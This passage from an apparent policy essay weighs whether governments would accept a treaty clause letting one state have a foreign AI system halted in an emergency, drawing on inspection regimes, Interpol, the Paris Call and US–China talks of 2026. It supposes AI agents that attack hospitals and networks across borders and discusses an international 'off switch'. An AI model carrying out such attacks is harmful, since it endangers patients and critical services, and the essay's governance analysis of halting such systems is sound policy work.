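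Governments fear that a rival will use the clause to harass them. The record of chemical weapons inspections is reassuring, since no state has requested a challenge inspection. But suspending a foreign AI system could win customers for the requesting state's own companies, which an inspection would not do. Interpol's red notices, which ask police around the world to find and provisionally arrest somebody, are a more worrying comparison because they are easy to request and therefore open to abuse. In November 2018, Thailand arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, because of a notice Bahrain had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him until February, which shows that cancelling a bad request may not undo its effects. The penalties for careless requests and the short interim halts described earlier address both problems,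 but a government would have to trust that reviewers would apply them to a powerful state.

States have better reason to fear exposing military systems. A request identifies particular machines, and answering it involves handing over logs. Armed forces also share systems. Kurosaki recounts a trial in April 2023 in which Britain, the United States and Australia linked their drones and retrained the AI models in flight. A halt in one country could affect the forces of all three. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. Any American law implementing a suspension clause would very likely include a similar exception.

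Dependence on foreign AI services gives governments reasons both to refuse such a clause and to accept it. By January 2026, more than 50 countries had started nearly 130 initiatives to build AI capabilities free of foreign control, according to an index cited by Kurosaki. Ministers who are spending public money to avoid a foreign cut-off will be reluctant to sign a treaty that permits one. But the June 2026 directive showed that they can lose a service without any treaty. A clause that exempted hospitals or gave them time to switch would leave them better protected than they are now, provided that the developer state didn't use its own law instead.

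Commercial loss is the easiest objection to answer with money, at least for a short halt. But money cannot restore the time a developer loses to competitors, and governments that regard AI leadership as a matter of national power will not accept compensation as a remedy for losing it. This is a good reason to leave training runs out of the first version of the clause, except where a run is itself attacking other systems.

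### The case for accepting

Reciprocal protection should appeal to any state with vulnerable networks, including powerful ones. The United States hosts more systems that might misbehave than most countries do, but it also has many hospitals, banks and power companies that a foreign AI agent could attack. The motive is weaker for strong states, however, because they can often get a system halted by calling the host government. They would benefit most from the clause when the host is hostile or badly organised, but hostile states are the least likely to join.

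States might also accept such a clause as an alternative to sabotaging one another's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, states build an internationally agreed "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous development and deployment. In another, they slow one another down by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low with the off switch and high with the threats of sabotage. They also doubt that mutual sabotage would be stable, because it would require security good enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but poor enough that rival governments could still see the project and damage it.

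The ratings are their own judgements, and both work for MIRI, which favours an eventual halt. Their off switch is also far more ambitious than a clause for individual emergencies. Still, the comparison makes sense for A and B, because A has less reason to break into the data centre tonight if it has a lawful way to get the agent stopped by morning.

A might not give up the option of breaking in. Kurosaki explains that Britain and the United States have avoided accepting sovereignty as a firm rule in cyberspace partly because it would constrain their own intelligence agencies. They might accept a clause that added a lawful route to suspension and left their other options open, but such a clause would be worth less to B. One compromise would forbid A from interfering with the machines while a request is pending, as long as B keeps to its deadlines.

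Little evidence suggests that a suspension clause would lead to fewer unilateral cut-offs. Washington imposed the chip rule only five months after the June directive. Governments use export controls for purposes unrelated to emergencies, and few would give them up in exchange for such a clause.

Limited liability has persuaded states to join treaties before. Many countries joined the oil-spill conventions, under which tanker owners accept liability without proof of fault in return for a cap on what they owe. The United States stayed out, partly because it thought the international limits were too low, and passed its own law in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. A liability cap might therefore attract many smaller states but not the United States, which has the largest AI companies.

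### Where governments stood in late 2026

No major government has proposed a clause that would let a foreign state have an AI system halted. Some have agreed to parts of such a clause, mostly in non-binding form.

In his September speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, El Cronista reports. The same month, he brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Such an accord gives A no right to request anything. Any full treaty would also need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The boarding agreements avoided that step because the United States concluded them as executive agreements.

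Yet the administration was talking to China at the same time, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). In late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese one to AI. Both governments promised a further exchange in November.

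Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In the hospital case, the developer state would warn the victim. That would help A, which otherwise might not know for days whose agent was attacking it, but the channel does not give A a way to demand a halt.

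Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month.

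According to Bessent, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Each government would presumably choose those humans itself, and nothing in the statement suggests that either would let the other halt its military systems.

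China has long promoted "cyber sovereignty", so it would almost certainly refuse to let another state halt AI systems on Chinese machines. But as Kurosaki recalls, Xi said in 2015 that governments should not carry out, back or "connive at" cyber operations that harm another country's security. A host state that knowingly leaves a dangerous agent running comes close to conniving at such an operation. Beijing might therefore accept a duty to suspend systems through its own officials, particularly if it kept the power to decide when to do so.

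Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. A suspension clause is much narrower, but it would probably need some of the same trust between states.

The most relevant text is the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which French President Emmanuel Macron's office announced on 9 November. Developers who sign it commit to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the announcement set no timetable or sanctions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

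In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the call is soft in obligation, and it delegates no power to order a halt. It is still useful, because a suspension clause cannot work unless operators have a switch to halt their systems. The text, as reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is a very general argument for delegation.

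The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands (Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*; roughly, "Macron pushes for tighter oversight of AI"). Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not among the six. Bessent attended for the United States. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and planned to put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

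Al Bayan found no official representative of the European Union on the list of participants. The EU may see less need for a treaty than others do, since it can already put pressure on any developer that wants to sell there. At an event beside the General Assembly, speakers argued that companies will build to the strictest standard because separate versions for each jurisdiction would cost too much. That works for design rules such as a built-in stop function, but it helps less during an attack, when the agent may be running outside the EU for a customer who sells nothing in Europe. Macron has since proposed that companies be required to accept the Paris Call's principles for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then, 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call.

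At the UN, calls are more direct but come mostly from people who cannot bind a state. At the September event, a coalition of scientists, lawmakers and civil society groups asked for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). At the Barbados summit, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The summit was not meant to produce a treaty, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

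### Making the clause cheaper to join

The Paris Call suggests that many governments will accept a general principle if nobody can enforce it. To persuade them to accept a binding duty, drafters can soften particular parts of the clause and leave the rest firm.

Opt-in declarations let a state join the treaty first and accept the default-consent timer later, or only for certain kinds of halt. Since 1946, states have been able to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance through a similar optional declaration. Fewer than half of UN members have one in force, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s after the court agreed to hear a case that Nicaragua had brought against it. An AI treaty with an optional timer would probably get more signatures, but most of the major powers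 would probably not accept the timer. The treaty would still be worth having if the states that host data centres for others opted in.

A military exemption is probably unavoidable, so the main question is how to word it. If it covers any data centre with a military customer, operators will have a reason to take on a small defence contract to avoid suspension. The exemption should cover only the military work, and the host state should have to confirm that its own officers have checked the system for the reported fault.

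States may also want to judge for themselves what counts as military. France once excluded from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction anything it considered a domestic matter. When France sued Norway over unpaid loans, Norway relied on the French exclusion, since such limits apply in both directions, and in 1957 the court dismissed the case without ruling on the debt. A treaty could copy that reciprocity. If a state called its commercial systems military, others would soon do the same when it needed a halt.

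A yearly cap on requests limits harassment and lets a government tell its parliament the maximum number it could face. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Suppose state B receives an average of six valid requests a year, arriving at random. Requests would exceed a cap of ten in about 4% of years. But emergencies caused by AI agents are likely to come in clusters, because one faulty model can produce hundreds of attacks in a week. States friendly to B could also use up the quota early with trivial requests. A cap should therefore apply to each requesting state separately, count related attacks as one, and not apply when lives are at risk.

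Drills are the cheapest and least controversial of these measures. They show hospitals which of their systems fail when a model goes offline, and they give finance ministries figures for the cost of a halt. They would also reveal which members have nobody to answer a message. Rich members could then pay for shared response teams in poorer ones, many of which would otherwise be agreeing to a time-limited suspension clause they could not use.

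A short trial period suits a new kind of rule, because governments can vote on whether to continue once they have seen it in use. Finke proposes a five-year limit on AI training, with a possible two-year extension while the parties settle the conditions for relaxing it, but warns that developers could use the last months before a fixed expiry to prepare for a burst of activity. This is less of a concern for a suspension clause, which restricts nobody until an emergency occurs. A trial of two or three years could work, though it might end before anyone requests a suspension.

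Finke found that none of the treaties surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover states that want to leave earlier. Several let a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

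Finke recommends that a treaty on AI training require four months' notice before withdrawal. That is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. It is shorter than the notice periods in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

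For a suspension clause, by contrast, notice of withdrawal mainly has to prevent a host from leaving in the middle of a case. If no suspension may last more than 45 days, three months' notice would cover the halt and most of the review. The notice period could be shorter still if existing obligations continued to apply to pending cases. An easy exit makes joining a smaller commitment, and a state that wants to leave will cooperate poorly in an emergency anyway.

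### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. A good deal of history supports this view. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September states had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The boarding agreements also followed an embarrassing incident at sea, in which the *So San* was released with its missiles.

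The same cases show that even a major disaster may not persuade states to let outsiders order emergency measures on their territory. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn and help one another, but they gave nobody the right to have a neighbour's reactor shut down. The World Health Organization's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement in response to COVID-19, which had killed millions of people. The agreement states that the organisation's secretariat has no authority to order lockdowns or other national measures.

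States sometimes sign a treaty before a crisis prompts them to. They signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The convention mostly committed them to cooperate and do research, but it gave negotiators a starting point for the Montreal Protocol, which set binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals two years later.

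The incidents of summer 2026 seem to have had a comparable effect. They were alarming but killed nobody, and within five months they had helped to produce a US–China incident channel, the Paris Call and a UN summit, none of which created binding obligations. On this evidence, a worse incident might well lead to a binding duty to warn, and perhaps to a duty on hosts to halt the agent themselves. It is less likely to lead to a timer or an international officer who can order the halt, unless governments have already tried them on a smaller scale.

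Preparation also affects how fast states can move. The Chernobyl conventions took only five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subjects they cover before the accident. For AI, the equivalent would be an agreed request form, a list of contact offices, and laws that allow officials to halt a system in a data centre. States could prepare all of these without waiting for a crisis, and most would limit their sovereignty very little.

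States' willingness to accept such a clause also depends on the kind of crisis. If a private company's AI agent locks hospital computer systems in both the United States and China, the two governments will have a common problem. If the agent attacks only one country while running in the other, and nobody is sure who is behind it, the country under attack may see an act of war, and its allies will be unwilling to negotiate a clause that requires them to trust the country where the agent is running.
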